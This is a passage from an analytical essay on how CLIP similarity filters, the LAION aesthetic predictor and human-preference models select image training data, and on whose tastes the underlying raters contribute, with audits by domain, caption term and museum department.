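# Whose taste is encoded when learned aesthetic and similarity scores curate training data

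## How a learned score decides what enters a training set

Text-to-image generators and many models that recognise objects in photographs learn from large collections of images paired with text. Developers take most of this material from the web, and the largest public collections hold billions of items, too many for people to review. Developers therefore use other models, called scorers, to sort the items. A scorer gives each item a number, the developer picks a threshold, and items that score below it are left out of training.

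Some scorers learn what a good item is from people who rated how much they liked pictures, and others learn it from captions that website owners wrote for their own purposes. Either way, the score carries those people's habits and tastes into every model trained on the data it selects. Researchers have begun to trace whose tastes these are.

### Why developers filter

Most image-text datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. Software goes through the pages and pulls out every image that has alt-text, the description that a screen reader reads aloud to blind visitors. Alt-text can serve as a caption, but a lot of it is useless for that purpose. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text and 10.9% of those that did had something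 like "blank". Website owners also write much of the rest for search engines. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing filters, mentions a picture of a bicycle whose caption is "IMG_2187.jpg". The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also notes problems with boilerplate, spam and duplicates.

There are too many candidate images to check by hand. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a public dataset from the German-founded non-profit LAION that started from about 50 billion image-text pairs. One person would need nearly 1,600 years to look at them all, at one pair per second without sleep.

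Filtering also improves results, at least on the tests developers care about. Gadre and colleagues trained the same model with the same computing budget on a raw pool of 12.8 billion pairs and on the 30% of those pairs with the highest similarity scores. Filtering raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, from 72.3% to 76.4%. In their smaller runs, random subsets of the pool never beat the whole pool, so the gain comes from which pairs the filter keeps.

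### The similarity filter

The usual way to check whether a caption fits its picture relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one that turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, which allows roughly a billion possible pairings, and pushed the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of false pairs apart. The OpenAI team collected the 400 million training pairs from the web with 500,000 search queries, built around every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. CLIP's measure of fit therefore reflects how text and images went together in that collection.

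Closeness here is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

To compute cosine similarity, a filter multiplies two embeddings entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the embeddings' magnitudes. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and embeddings at right angles score 0. A similarity filter runs both items in a pair through CLIP, computes this score, and keeps the pair if the score clears the threshold.

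Real image-caption pairs have surprisingly low similarity scores. With ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, half the pairs in the DataComp pool score below 0.247 and only one in a hundred reaches 0.384. A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so even in good pairs the image and caption embeddings are far from parallel. The scores are useful for ranking pairs, but they don't show where a caption starts to match its image, so somebody has to choose the cutoff.

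LAION built its first large dataset, LAION-400M, by dropping image-text pairs with a CLIP similarity score below 0.30. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) write only that this value was "selected based on human inspections". For LAION-5B, the cut-off was 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for other languages, which were scored with a separate multilingual CLIP model. Gadre and colleagues chose a share of the data to keep instead of a fixed score. They trained a model on the data left by each of many cut-offs and found that keeping roughly the top 30% worked best on their tests. With scores from ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model, that share begins at 0.243.

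Suppose ViT-B/32, the CLIP version LAION used, gives a score of 0.29 to a photograph of a teapot with the alt-text "blue enamel teapot". LAION-400M would exclude the pair, while LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, would include it. The score can't be compared directly with DataComp's cutoff of 0.243, which comes from ViT-L/14, a larger model that generally gives lower scores (its median is 0.203). Comparing ranks is safer. On ViT-B/32, 0.29 falls between the cutoffs for the top 30% of the pool (0.281) and the top 20% (0.300). If ViT-L/14 ranked the pair in the same band, the pair would score between 0.243 and 0.266 and narrowly pass. If ViT-L/14 itself gave the pair 0.29, the pair would be well inside the top 20%.

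Lowering the ViT-B/32 cutoff by only 0.019, from 0.300 to 0.281, adds about 1.3 billion pairs from the DataComp pool. For DataComp-1B, the dataset they finally released, Gadre and colleagues filtered by score and also sorted the images into 100,000 clusters by their embeddings. They kept only the clusters nearest to some ImageNet image, which cut 3.8 billion pairs to 1.4 billion.

### The aesthetic predictor

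A blurred, badly lit photograph of a teapot can match its caption perfectly, which is a problem for people who want to train an image generator. LAION therefore added a second scorer, which rates how images look, called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor (LAP). *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes it as a model that predicts the answer people gave when asked how much they liked an image, from 1 to 10. The ratings came from three collections, mostly the work of hobby photographers and AI enthusiasts.

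CLIP's ViT-L/14 turns the image into an embedding of 768 numbers. LAP computes a single score from that embedding, without using the image itself or its caption.

The published code shows how simple the second step is. In *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a copy of LAP in the open image-quality library IQA-PyTorch, the model has five layers, which take 768 numbers (the input size stated in another copy, *aesthetic scorer*) to 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and finally 1. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W and adds a list of constants b. Networks of this kind normally have a non-linear function between the layers, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In LAP's code the ReLU lines are commented out, so the computer skips them. Only dropout remains between the layers. It randomly blanks out some numbers during training and does nothing afterwards.

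Without the non-linear functions, the layers collapse into one. For the first two:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is again one table of weights times x, plus constants. Repeat this for all five layers and the whole model becomes

s = w · x + b

where x is the image's embedding, w is a list of 768 weights and b is a single constant. The code stores 927,969 numbers. At scoring time, 769 would give the same results. (The extra layers may have affected how training went, but they add nothing to what the finished model can express.)

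LAION's team judged by eye when it chose to release a linear scorer. Schuhmann reports that versions with ReLU predicted the ratings with slightly lower error, but that the linear model gave the most appealing results "in our subjective view" when the team used it to rank LAION's images.

The formula has a geometric reading. The code scales every embedding to length 1 before scoring it, so the score depends only on the angle θ between the image's embedding and w:

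s = ‖w‖ × cos θ + b

Apart from the fixed stretch and shift, this is a cosine similarity. The aesthetic filter works like the similarity filter, except that it compares every image in the dataset with the same "caption", the direction w. Anything LAP encodes about taste is in that one direction. LAION had already used a similar idea with an earlier predictor, V1, which was trained on only four or five thousand ratings. LAION averaged the embeddings of images in each score band and let users of its search page add the resulting "aesthetic embedding" to their query to favour prettier pictures.

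LAP scores every image along a single direction in the embedding space, so it also applies the same standard to all of them. A change in the embedding that adds half a point to a landscape's score adds half a point to the score of a technical diagram or a police photograph. LAP can score one genre higher than another, but it cannot use different criteria for each genre. CLIP softens this somewhat because its image network is non-linear, so the same edit to two pictures may change their embeddings differently.

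### From 50 billion pairs to 625,000

LAION filtered by similarity first, then applied LAP to the English pairs. The counts below come from Schuhmann and colleagues' paper on LAION-5B and from Schuhmann's announcement of the aesthetic subsets. The two sources differ on the number of English pairs (2.32 and 2.37 billion), and the shares are based on 2.37 billion. Each subset contains the ones below it.

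| Stage | Image-text pairs | Share of English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Common Crawl | about 50 billion | |
| LAION-5B, after the similarity filter | 5.85 billion | |
| English captions | 2.32–2.37 billion | 100% |
| LAP score 4.5 or more | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 or more | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 or more | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 or more | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 or more | 3 million | 0.13% |
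| 6.5 or more | 625,000 | 0.026% |

Raising the threshold from 4.5 to 5 halves the data, while raising it from 5 to 6 divides it by fifty, so a developer who moves the threshold by one point may get a very different dataset. At 6.5, about one English pair in 3,800 remains. The V1 predictor scored 120 million pairs above 7, but it used a different scale, so its numbers can't be compared with these.

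The team behind the first Stable Diffusion, the open image generator of 2022, trained it on the subset with scores of 5 or more. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of LAP, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues found that researchers widely use the 6.5 subset to fine-tune generators and test new training methods. After researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in the parent dataset, LAION replaced it with Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs (*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, 2025).

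### Preference models and quality classifiers

A preference model learns from people's choices between images, usually generated ones, and predicts which image people would pick. Developers use it to filter data, rank outputs and tune the generator itself, in which case it is called a reward model. For example, a Tencent team included an aesthetic reward in the last phase of training *WeLM-Image* (2026).

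Developers use quality classifiers to score web text and drop the pages that score low. OpenAI trained one for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to pick out sources like Wikipedia. A classifier's standard of quality depends on the examples of good writing its developers supply.

### Who scores images for looks today

The first Stable Diffusion is four years old, but its training data still matters, partly because developers still filter images by taste. Technical reports from 2026 describe aesthetic scoring at nearly every stage of assembling images, although most teams no longer use LAP.

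*ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (Baidu, 2026) gives the fullest account. Baidu scores every image in the pre-training pool with its own model, then uses the scores to filter images and to decide how often each one is used to train the generator. A low-scoring image can therefore stay in the pool but rarely be used. Baidu rejected LAP because it gave AI-generated pictures disproportionately high scores. On a benchmark of 1,000 images, LAP's ranking correlated with human judgments at 0.29, compared with 0.74 for Baidu's model. Baidu labeled the benchmark with the same comparison method it had developed for annotating its training data, so some of that gap probably reflects agreement with the kind of annotator Baidu selects.

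Other projects keep a simple threshold. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), an open dataset from the company Jasper, dropped images from LAION and a similar collection, COYO, if their aesthetic score was below 5.0. Together with a minimum resolution, that left about 91 million of some 2.8 billion images. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) removes images that score below 60 on ArtiMuse, a newer aesthetic model, and *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also screens out images with poor visual appeal. *SeFi-Image* (2026) applies an aesthetic minimum to the small, hand-picked set used for fine-tuning. Synthetic training images are also filtered by score. *Fine-T2I* (2026) keeps generated images only if they score above 5.5 on Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, and *BlendFusion* (2026) still offers LAP itself as an optional filter for computer-rendered scenes.

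The newer scorers are far larger than LAP. Baidu's is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, with eight billion parameters, and its taste can't be written down as one direction. Instead of training an aesthetic scorer, *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) has a general-purpose vision-language model grade each picture for composition, colour and artistic expression, and keeps the top 70%. This approach has no panel of raters to look up, so the origin of its taste is harder to trace than LAP's.

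*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an extra filter on aspect ratio, brightness and a "natural score" lowered the model's score on a text-rendering test from 0.52 to 0.12. The developers left the filter out. It was not an aesthetic predictor in LAP's sense, so the result is more about the risks of heuristic filters than those of aesthetic ones.

All of these teams publish their methods, but commercial developers often do not. Taylor and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose makers describe its 2024 training data only as a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data".

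## Who gave the ratings behind the scores

LAP is one of the few aesthetic scorers whose raters outsiders can trace, though LAION published only part of the record. Taylor and colleagues pieced together much of the rest through trace ethnography, a method proposed by Geiger and Ribes that reconstructs what people did from the documents they left behind. Taylor's team used LAION's announcement, the repositories with LAP's code and training ratings, a 2012 paper on the oldest set of ratings, and a YouTube video about ten minutes long.

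LAION's announcement lists three sets of ratings but links to only two. A Google search for the third, LAION-Logos, returned only pages that referred to the announcement. Taylor and colleagues then searched LAION's public server on Discord, a chat platform, and found a video that LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, had posted in 2022. The video is unlisted, so search engines don't show it. In it, he explains how he built LAP and where to find the logo ratings. The download page for those ratings has a one-sentence description and had 40 downloads in the month before the researchers wrote.

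Taylor and colleagues considered whether it was ethical to use an unlisted video, and justified it partly by pointing out that LAION itself defends scraping other people's work. They acknowledge that they did not interview Schuhmann, so they can say which ratings he used but not why he chose them.

### Three sets of ratings

The oldest and largest set is Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA). Three computer vision researchers, Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, scraped it in 2012 from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where photographers enter themed contests and vote on the entries. They did not ask the site's members for consent. Taylor and colleagues infer that the voters were mostly western from the site's language and a World Bank estimate that less than a third of the world's population was online in those years. The inference is reasonable, but nobody counted how many voters came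 from each country.

The second set, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, came from a Discord bot run by John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI. People in AI-art communities typed prompts, the bot generated pictures, and people rated them from 1 to 10. Biderman, in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, reports more than 238,000 images but only about 176,000 ratings, so tens of thousands of pictures were never rated. The participants did consent, and they released their prompts, pictures and ratings into the public domain. The 50 most active of the 294 raters gave 87.4% of the ratings, an average of roughly 3,000 each. In his documentation, Pressman warns that the raters were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, probably from the United States and Europe, whose taste would lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". He did not survey them, so this is also an informed guess.

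LAION-Logos is the smallest set. Schuhmann collected it to improve LAP's scoring of images that contain text. Eighteen LAION volunteers rated images from LAION-5B, the dataset LAP would later filter.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of LAP's training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Mean ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
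| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |
| Raters | members of a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 LAION volunteers |
| What a score means | how good the photograph is for its contest theme | how good the picture is | how good the picture is |

The image counts come from Taylor and colleagues, and their logo count doesn't match LAION's. Schuhmann mentions 15,000 logo images in his announcement, but the set online holds 26,730. In the video he says he can no longer find the code that prepared the training data, and he asks volunteers to redo that work. So it is unclear exactly which logos LAP was trained on.

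### What a single vote is worth

Schuhmann trained LAP on each image's average rating, which changes how much each rater counts. AVA holds about 54 million votes, more than 99% of the total across the three sets, but it supplies only 60% of the training examples because each photograph's votes become one average. One vote in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions therefore carries about as much weight as 175 votes in AVA. If the fifty busiest raters spread their votes evenly over the images, they account for about 30% of LAP's training data.

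Averaging also discards disagreement among voters. Suppose half the voters give one photograph a 9 and the other half give it a 2, while another photograph gets equal numbers of 5s and 6s. Both average 5.5, so LAP learns to score them the same. Murray and colleagues kept the full spread of votes for each photograph for this reason. They found that the photographs voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional, for example because they used a technique in a new way. Schuhmann had access to the spread of votes, but LAP does not use it.

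Most images in the other two sets had only one rating. If one person gave a generated picture a 9, LAP's training target for it was 9, even if other people would have rated it differently. One person's odd reaction to one picture mostly cancels out, because LAP has only 769 effective parameters, fitted to more than 400,000 images. But preferences that the busiest raters share still affect the scores, as does a strong preference that one very active rater applies thousands of times.

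LAION describes LAP as predicting how much people said they liked an image, but AVA voters were instead asked to judge photographs against a contest theme, such as skyscapes, so scores from different contests aren't comparable. Murray and colleagues found that contests on themes with negative emotions, like fear, drew lower scores overall. LAP was trained on the scores without the themes, so it may have learned to give gloomy subjects lower scores.

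### Schuhmann's own eye

The video shows that Schuhmann chose the linear model himself, although LAION's announcement presents the choice as the team's judgment. He made LAP on his own, and he says the linear model worked best for his purposes "just from visual inspection".

He settled the mix of ratings in the same way. According to Taylor and colleagues, he chose to weight the three sets equally because, by his "subjective taste", it was best to include each set in the training data once. Taken literally, that gives equal weight to each image, not to each set, so AVA counts nearly ten times as much as LAION-Logos because it has nearly ten times as many images. On that reading, the sizes of the collections determined how much weight contest photographers got relative to AI hobbyists, though that is a question of taste.

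The evidence supports a weaker claim than Taylor and colleagues' conclusion that LAP was designed to the taste of one man. Schuhmann chose among models that he had fitted to other people's votes, and he reports that the rejected versions predicted those votes only slightly better. His taste could decide between similar candidates, but it could not make LAP give high scores to images that the ratings as a whole marked down. He also presented LAP as unfinished and encouraged others to try larger rating sets and other models. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

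### The raters behind newer preference models

Preference models learn from choices between images, so raters don't have to decide what a score of 6 means. Developers still have to decide whose choices to collect, and the four best-known projects each decided differently.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from volunteers through a free web app advertised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. After a pick, the app replaced the rejected image with a new one. The training data contains 583,747 choices by 4,375 people. Kirstain and colleagues see an advantage in having users judge images made from their own prompts, because they know what the prompt was meant to produce. They also asked a second group to predict the users' choices. The team calls this group expert annotators, and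 a footnote explains that they were the team's friends and colleagues. This group got 68.0% right, against 56.8% for random guessing (the scoring gives partial credit for ties). A CLIP-based aesthetic predictor, which takes the image but not the prompt as input, also scored 56.8%.

Little is known about volunteer raters, a drawback that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Preference Score v2*. They also found that 35% of the Pick-a-Pic examples use a prompt that appears more than 50 times. For their own model, HPSv2, they hired 57 contractors, 50 to rank images and 7 to check the work. Thirty-two were women, and 37 were between 25 and 35. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images, the checkers compared the results with their own answers, and 61% of candidates were hired. Those who disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices well. Wu and colleagues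 describe the group as ordinary people without training in art appreciation, although the paper's comparison table lists them as experts.

Just one person ranked each group of training images in HPSv2's data, and most images in LAP's two smaller sets also had a single rater. Ten people ranked each group of HPSv2's test images. Their agreement was 93% when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, an older and much weaker generator. It was only 65% for images from two versions of Stable Diffusion, which suggests that people agree much less about which of two decent images is better than about which image is broken.

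For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked with a professional annotation company whose staff mostly had at least a college-level education. Over two months the annotators produced 136,892 comparisons, and inspectors checked each annotation and sent back invalid ones. Two of these raters agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. Xu and colleagues built their test set from prompts handled by raters who agreed more with the researchers, so the model's published accuracy partly measures agreement with the team that made it. They also list deviation from "the average or mainstream human preference" among the faults they want to correct in image generators, so an unusual style counts as a defect even before anyone has rated it.

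### HPSv3's entrance test and its agreement rule

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used the strictest procedure. Its raters were 56% women, and 88.95% were between 18 and 40, with the 21–30 group the largest at 38.65%. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Ma and colleagues present the group's youth as a strength because it captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers".

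To qualify, raters had to match the verdict of twenty professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs of images (80%), drawn at random from 600 pairs the artists had judged. The artists agreed with one another 80% of the time too. A simple calculation gives a candidate who shares the artists' verdict on 90% of pairs about a 96% chance of passing, and one who shares it on 70% about a 24% chance. The test keeps out careless people, but also most attentive people who disagree with the artists on three pairs in ten.

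Each pair that the team had annotated itself then went to between 9 and 19 raters. Of these pairs, Ma and colleagues trained only on those where the raters' confidence exceeded 95%. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* against aligning image generators to one aesthetic standard, object that this discards disagreement, which is where unconventional taste would show up. They add that HPSv3 gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical polished AI images reach 10 to 15. The painting's score is close to the 5.31 that images from Stable Diffusion 3 average on HPSv3's own benchmark.

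The objection is right about the rule, but the rule covered less than half of the training pairs. Guo and colleagues write that HPSv3 learned only from pairs with more than 95% agreement, but the supplement to Ma and colleagues' paper lists 1.52 million training pairs, of which 652,000, or 43%, went through that rule. Another 620,000 were random samples from Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward plus choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney, and these faced neither the artists' test nor the agreement rule. The remaining 250,000 came from HPSv2's data and were selected by a separate model that the team had trained on a hand-picked set, so they were also filtered for taste, though less visibly.

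The 95% rule is also looser than it sounds, because confidence is not simply the share of raters who agreed. Ma and colleagues give an example in which eight of nine raters agreed and the confidence was 0.98. The rule still removes close calls. Ma and colleagues report that agreement averaged 76.5% in their data against 59.9% in HPSv2's, and they treat this as evidence of better annotation. Better annotation may explain some of the difference, but agreement would also rise if the images differed more clearly, or if the raters were hired after showing that they agree with the same twenty artists.

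### Does a narrow group have a narrow taste?

Caldas Vianna argued early on, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, that the ratings carry the taste of "a very select group". Anybody can visit the sites where ratings are collected, but the people who do already care about synthetic images and know where to vote. The claim about who votes is well supported, but the claim about taste also needs evidence that voters like different things from non-voters, which is harder to find.

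*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) analyses LAPIS, a dataset in which 553 people with at least 100 ratings each scored works of art. Individual differences account for 62% of the variation in the ratings. For AADB, a set of photographs, the figure is 46%. In that dataset 68 people gave 94% of the ratings, so Simulacra Aesthetic Captions isn't unusual in relying on a few busy raters. At least some of the variation between people is stable taste rather than noise. When the researchers split the LAPIS artworks in half, people's preferences for abstract over figurative art in one half had a correlation of 0.96 with their preferences in the other.

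If people differ this much, a pool of fifty could easily have an odd average, though not necessarily because its members are young, western or male. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) describes a model that predicts how much a particular person will like a picture. Removing all demographic details from its inputs lowered the rank correlation between its predictions and new people's ratings by only 0.008, from about 0.50. If that holds generally, we can infer little about what the raters like from the age and gender tables in the HPSv2 and HPSv3 papers. Interests may matter more. For example, people who enter photography contests have learned what wins them, which demographic tables don't record.

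Developers still have a practical reason to average ratings. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a study with five raters, models predicted the average rating substantially better than they predicted any one person's ratings. The study also concludes that taste does not transfer between people, but the evidence for that is weak. Models trained on one rater predicted that rater's other judgments about as badly as they predicted somebody else's, which suggests there was too little data per person.

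Ma and colleagues came closer to testing whether the rater pool matters. They trained the same kind of model on each of three rater pools and tested each version on all three. The table shows the percentage of choices each version predicted correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on ImageReward | Tested on Pick-a-Pic | Tested on HPSv2's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | **65.5** | 64.4 | 80.5 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | **70.6** | 80.2 |
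| HPSv2's data | 62.6 | 64.4 | **82.3** |

Every version does best on its own pool, but only by 2 to 6 percentage points over the nearest rival, so most of what the models learned carries over from volunteers on Reddit to paid contractors. Taste doesn't fully explain this advantage, because the three sets also use different prompts and images. However, all three pools consist of people whom AI researchers could reach online or through a contractor, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other people prefer.

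In LAP's scores, the raters' taste is also hard to separate from the choice of pictures they rated. About 60% of LAP's training images are contest photographs. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this may explain why LAP favours photorealism, which could happen even if the voters had no objection to other styles. The AVA voters never rated an Egyptian statue, so when LAP scores one, it extends a rule learned mostly from photographs, and a low score may mean only that the rule fits statues badly.

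### The case that beauty is shared

*Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) argues, by contrast, that beauty has an objective basis in the structure of images, which people and machines both pick up. If so, it would matter less that the raters were a small group, because they'd be reporting something that others could see too.

The evidence comes from comparing models trained on different data. Rusnak grouped AVA's photographs by their ratings and ran them through several models, including DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. For each image, a model's embeddings determine which other images are its nearest neighbours. The more these neighbours overlap between two models, the more similarly the models organise the images. The overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP was distinctly higher for photographs that AVA voters had rated as beautiful than for those rated ugly or in between. The same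 was true when DINOv2 was compared with VICReg, which never saw any text, and with ChineseCLIP, which learned almost entirely from Chinese data.

Rusnak tested two less interesting explanations. The models might be more familiar with attractive pictures, but in most layers the beautiful photographs were further from ImageNet's pictures than the ugly ones were. The beautiful photographs might also cover fewer subjects, which Rusnak showed, using subsets of ImageNet, makes models agree more by itself. Rusnak therefore used a classifier to keep only one picture per type of object in each group. This test also included APDDv2, a collection of mostly Asian art rated entirely by Chinese nationals. Models still agreed more on the beautiful pictures than on the ugly ones.

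This counts against the view that aesthetic ratings are arbitrary, because the voters were responding to something in the pictures that models with quite different training also detect. It is still unclear what that is, and Rusnak calls for more work to isolate it. It could be beauty, or it could be that contest-winning photographs tend to have one sharp, well-lit subject against a plain background, which would make them easier for any vision model to place than cluttered, blurry ones. The control for subject matter is also less reliable for art than for photographs, since the classifier had learned to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs and here had to label paintings.

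The result is also little evidence of whose taste is in the data. AVA's voters decided which of its photographs counted as beautiful, so the test relies on the judgments in question. ChineseCLIP broadens the range of models but adds no Chinese raters. APDDv2 does add Chinese raters, but they and the AVA voters rated different collections. Both groups could be responding to some real visual quality and still disagree about which of two pictures should clear a threshold. To find out whether they disagree, someone would have to ask both groups to rate the same pictures.

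## What the aesthetic predictor keeps and discards

The most direct way to learn which pictures LAP scores highly is to run it over large collections and compare the high-scoring pictures with the rest. Taylor and colleagues did this for three collections: LAION's own aesthetic dataset, the Metropolitan Museum of Art's public-domain images, and WikiArt, a community-edited online encyclopedia of visual art. They set the cutoff at 6.5 because computer vision researchers often use that score as the threshold for a high-quality image. One study they cite, on attacks that corrupt an image generator's training data, measured the quality of the generator's output by the share of pictures that scored above 6.5.

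### Where the highest-scoring pictures come from

Willison (2022), in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, describes a search engine that he and a collaborator built within weeks of the model's release in August 2022. It covers the 12,096,835 LAION-Aesthetics images with scores of 6 or more. They also counted the images by host. Pinterest had the most, with 1,043,949, followed by Fine Art America, which sells prints and posters, with 601,106. The stock-photo site 123RF, the shop platform Shopify and the photo host SmugMug came next.

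In their 2024 visual essay on LAION's datasets, *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp counted nearly 155 million Pinterest pairs in LAION-5B, or about one in forty. Pinterest supplies about one in twelve of the images that score 6 or more, roughly three times its share of the whole dataset. Shopify's share falls slightly, from 2.4% of the whole dataset to 2.0% of the images scoring 6 or more. These comparisons are rough because LAION-5B includes captions in many languages and the aesthetic subsets only English ones. The Pinterest result is plausible, though, because its users save pictures they like, so those pictures have already been selected once for looks before LAP scores them.

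Taylor and colleagues found that the top 25 domains supply about 52% of images at the 6.5 threshold, compared with about 36% of images that score 4.5 or more. Thirteen domains are on both lists. The 4.5 list consists mainly of shops, stock-photo sites and web hosts. Most of the 12 domains found only on the 6.5 list are smaller sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as Redbubble, DeviantArt, Flickr and 500px. The 25th domain on the 6.5 list is robertharding.com, a small photo agency.

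The filter includes these artists' work, usually without anyone asking them. Taylor and colleagues point out that illustrators and photographers who have lost work to image generators may be supplying the pictures that improve the generators.

### What the captions mention

Taylor and colleagues also searched the captions for words about gender, sexuality, religion and ethnicity, and checked whether images with those words reached 6.5 more or less often than other images. They took their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), from an earlier audit of a filter for web text, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021):

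PMI = log [ p(term, kept) / (p(term) × p(kept)) ]

Here p(term) is the share of captions that contain the word, p(kept) is the share of images that score at least 6.5, and p(term, kept) is the share of images that meet both conditions. The fraction is the pass rate of images whose captions contain the word divided by the pass rate of the whole collection. If the word and the score are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 and the PMI is 0. The collection contains 1.2 billion images that score at least 4.5, and about one in 1,900 of them passes.

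Converting a PMI into a pass rate requires the base of the logarithm, which neither audit gives. The base doesn't affect the direction of a result. Both audits cite *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990), which uses PMI with base-2 logarithms to find words that tend to occur together. In base 2, the PMI of −0.95 for "white" means that images with "white" in the caption pass at 0.52 times the overall rate. With natural logarithms, the figure would be 0.39.

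"Woman" or "women" has the highest PMI of all the terms and appears in the most captions at the 6.5 threshold, 15,706. Images whose captions mention men, Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ+ people pass less often than chance, while those whose captions mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians pass more often. Few captions that mention LGBTQ+ people remain at 6.5: 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender", 2 with "bisexual" and none with "non-binary".

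The smallest counts are weak evidence. About one in 1,900 captions from the full collection would land in the 6.5 subset by chance alone, so the zero for "non-binary" may partly reflect how rare the word was before filtering. Church and Hanks ignore pairs that occur five times or fewer because the measure becomes unstable. Their rule would exclude "bisexual" and "non-binary".

The same PMI can also come from very different numbers of images. Captions with "Latino", "Latina" or similar words have the same PMI as "white", −0.95, but only 26 of them are in the 6.5 subset, compared with 9,617 for "white". If the PMI uses a base-2 logarithm, random selection would have kept about 50 and 18,600, respectively.

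Taylor and colleagues found that images whose captions mention Asian or African people pass more often than those whose captions mention Latino, Caucasian or European people. They suggest that LAP may give higher scores to pictures of Asian and African people, or that people may rarely mention in captions that someone is white, which would leave most pictures of white people out of the count.

A third possibility is that the words often don't describe people. A search for "white" also returns white sofas and white dresses, and a search for "African" returns elephants and savannas at sunset. "Hindu" and "Buddhist" could match many travel photographs of temples. LAP never processes the captions, so a word can predict a score only through the kind of picture it tends to accompany. For the web-text filter, Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and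 "gay" to see what they were about. Nobody has published a similar check of LAION's captions, so we don't know whether the discarded images with "gay" in the caption are portraits, protest photographs or book covers.

The audit also starts from images that had already scored at least 4.5, so its caption counts leave out the pairs removed by LAP's first cut, about half of LAION's English pairs.

Taylor and colleagues describe the result for women as a male gaze, the idea that western art presents women for the pleasure of a male viewer. They worry that generators trained on so many pictures of women will make it easier to fabricate sexual images of them, though they don't test this. The caption counts fit their reading, but the paintings in WikiArt fit it less well. Only 3 of 1,923 nudes (0.2%) reach a score of 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits (4.9%). At a threshold of 6, 6% of nudes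 and 40% of portraits pass. If LAP had learned the taste for flattering pictures of women that the idea describes, I would expect it to score nudes higher.

 

A more ordinary explanation is that many pictures of women on the web are professional portraits and fashion shots, and that LAP gives high scores to professional portraits regardless of who is in them. Caption counts can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a picture of a woman and a picture of a man usually differ in much more than the sitter.

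### The Met: flat pictures and photographs of objects

The Met's collection spans more than 5,000 years, but only 177 of its 249,351 images, about one in 1,400, score 6.5 or higher. They are 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, two drawings, a piece of stained glass and a tempera painting. Hokusai (32 images) and Hiroshige (23), two nineteenth-century printmakers known for landscapes, account for almost a third.

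The table shows ten of the 19 departments, ordered by the share of their images that score 6 or more.

| Department | Images | Median score | Score 6 or more | Score 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21%) | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8.2%) | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4.1%) | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 (3.9%) | 49 |
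| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 (0.7%) | 13 |
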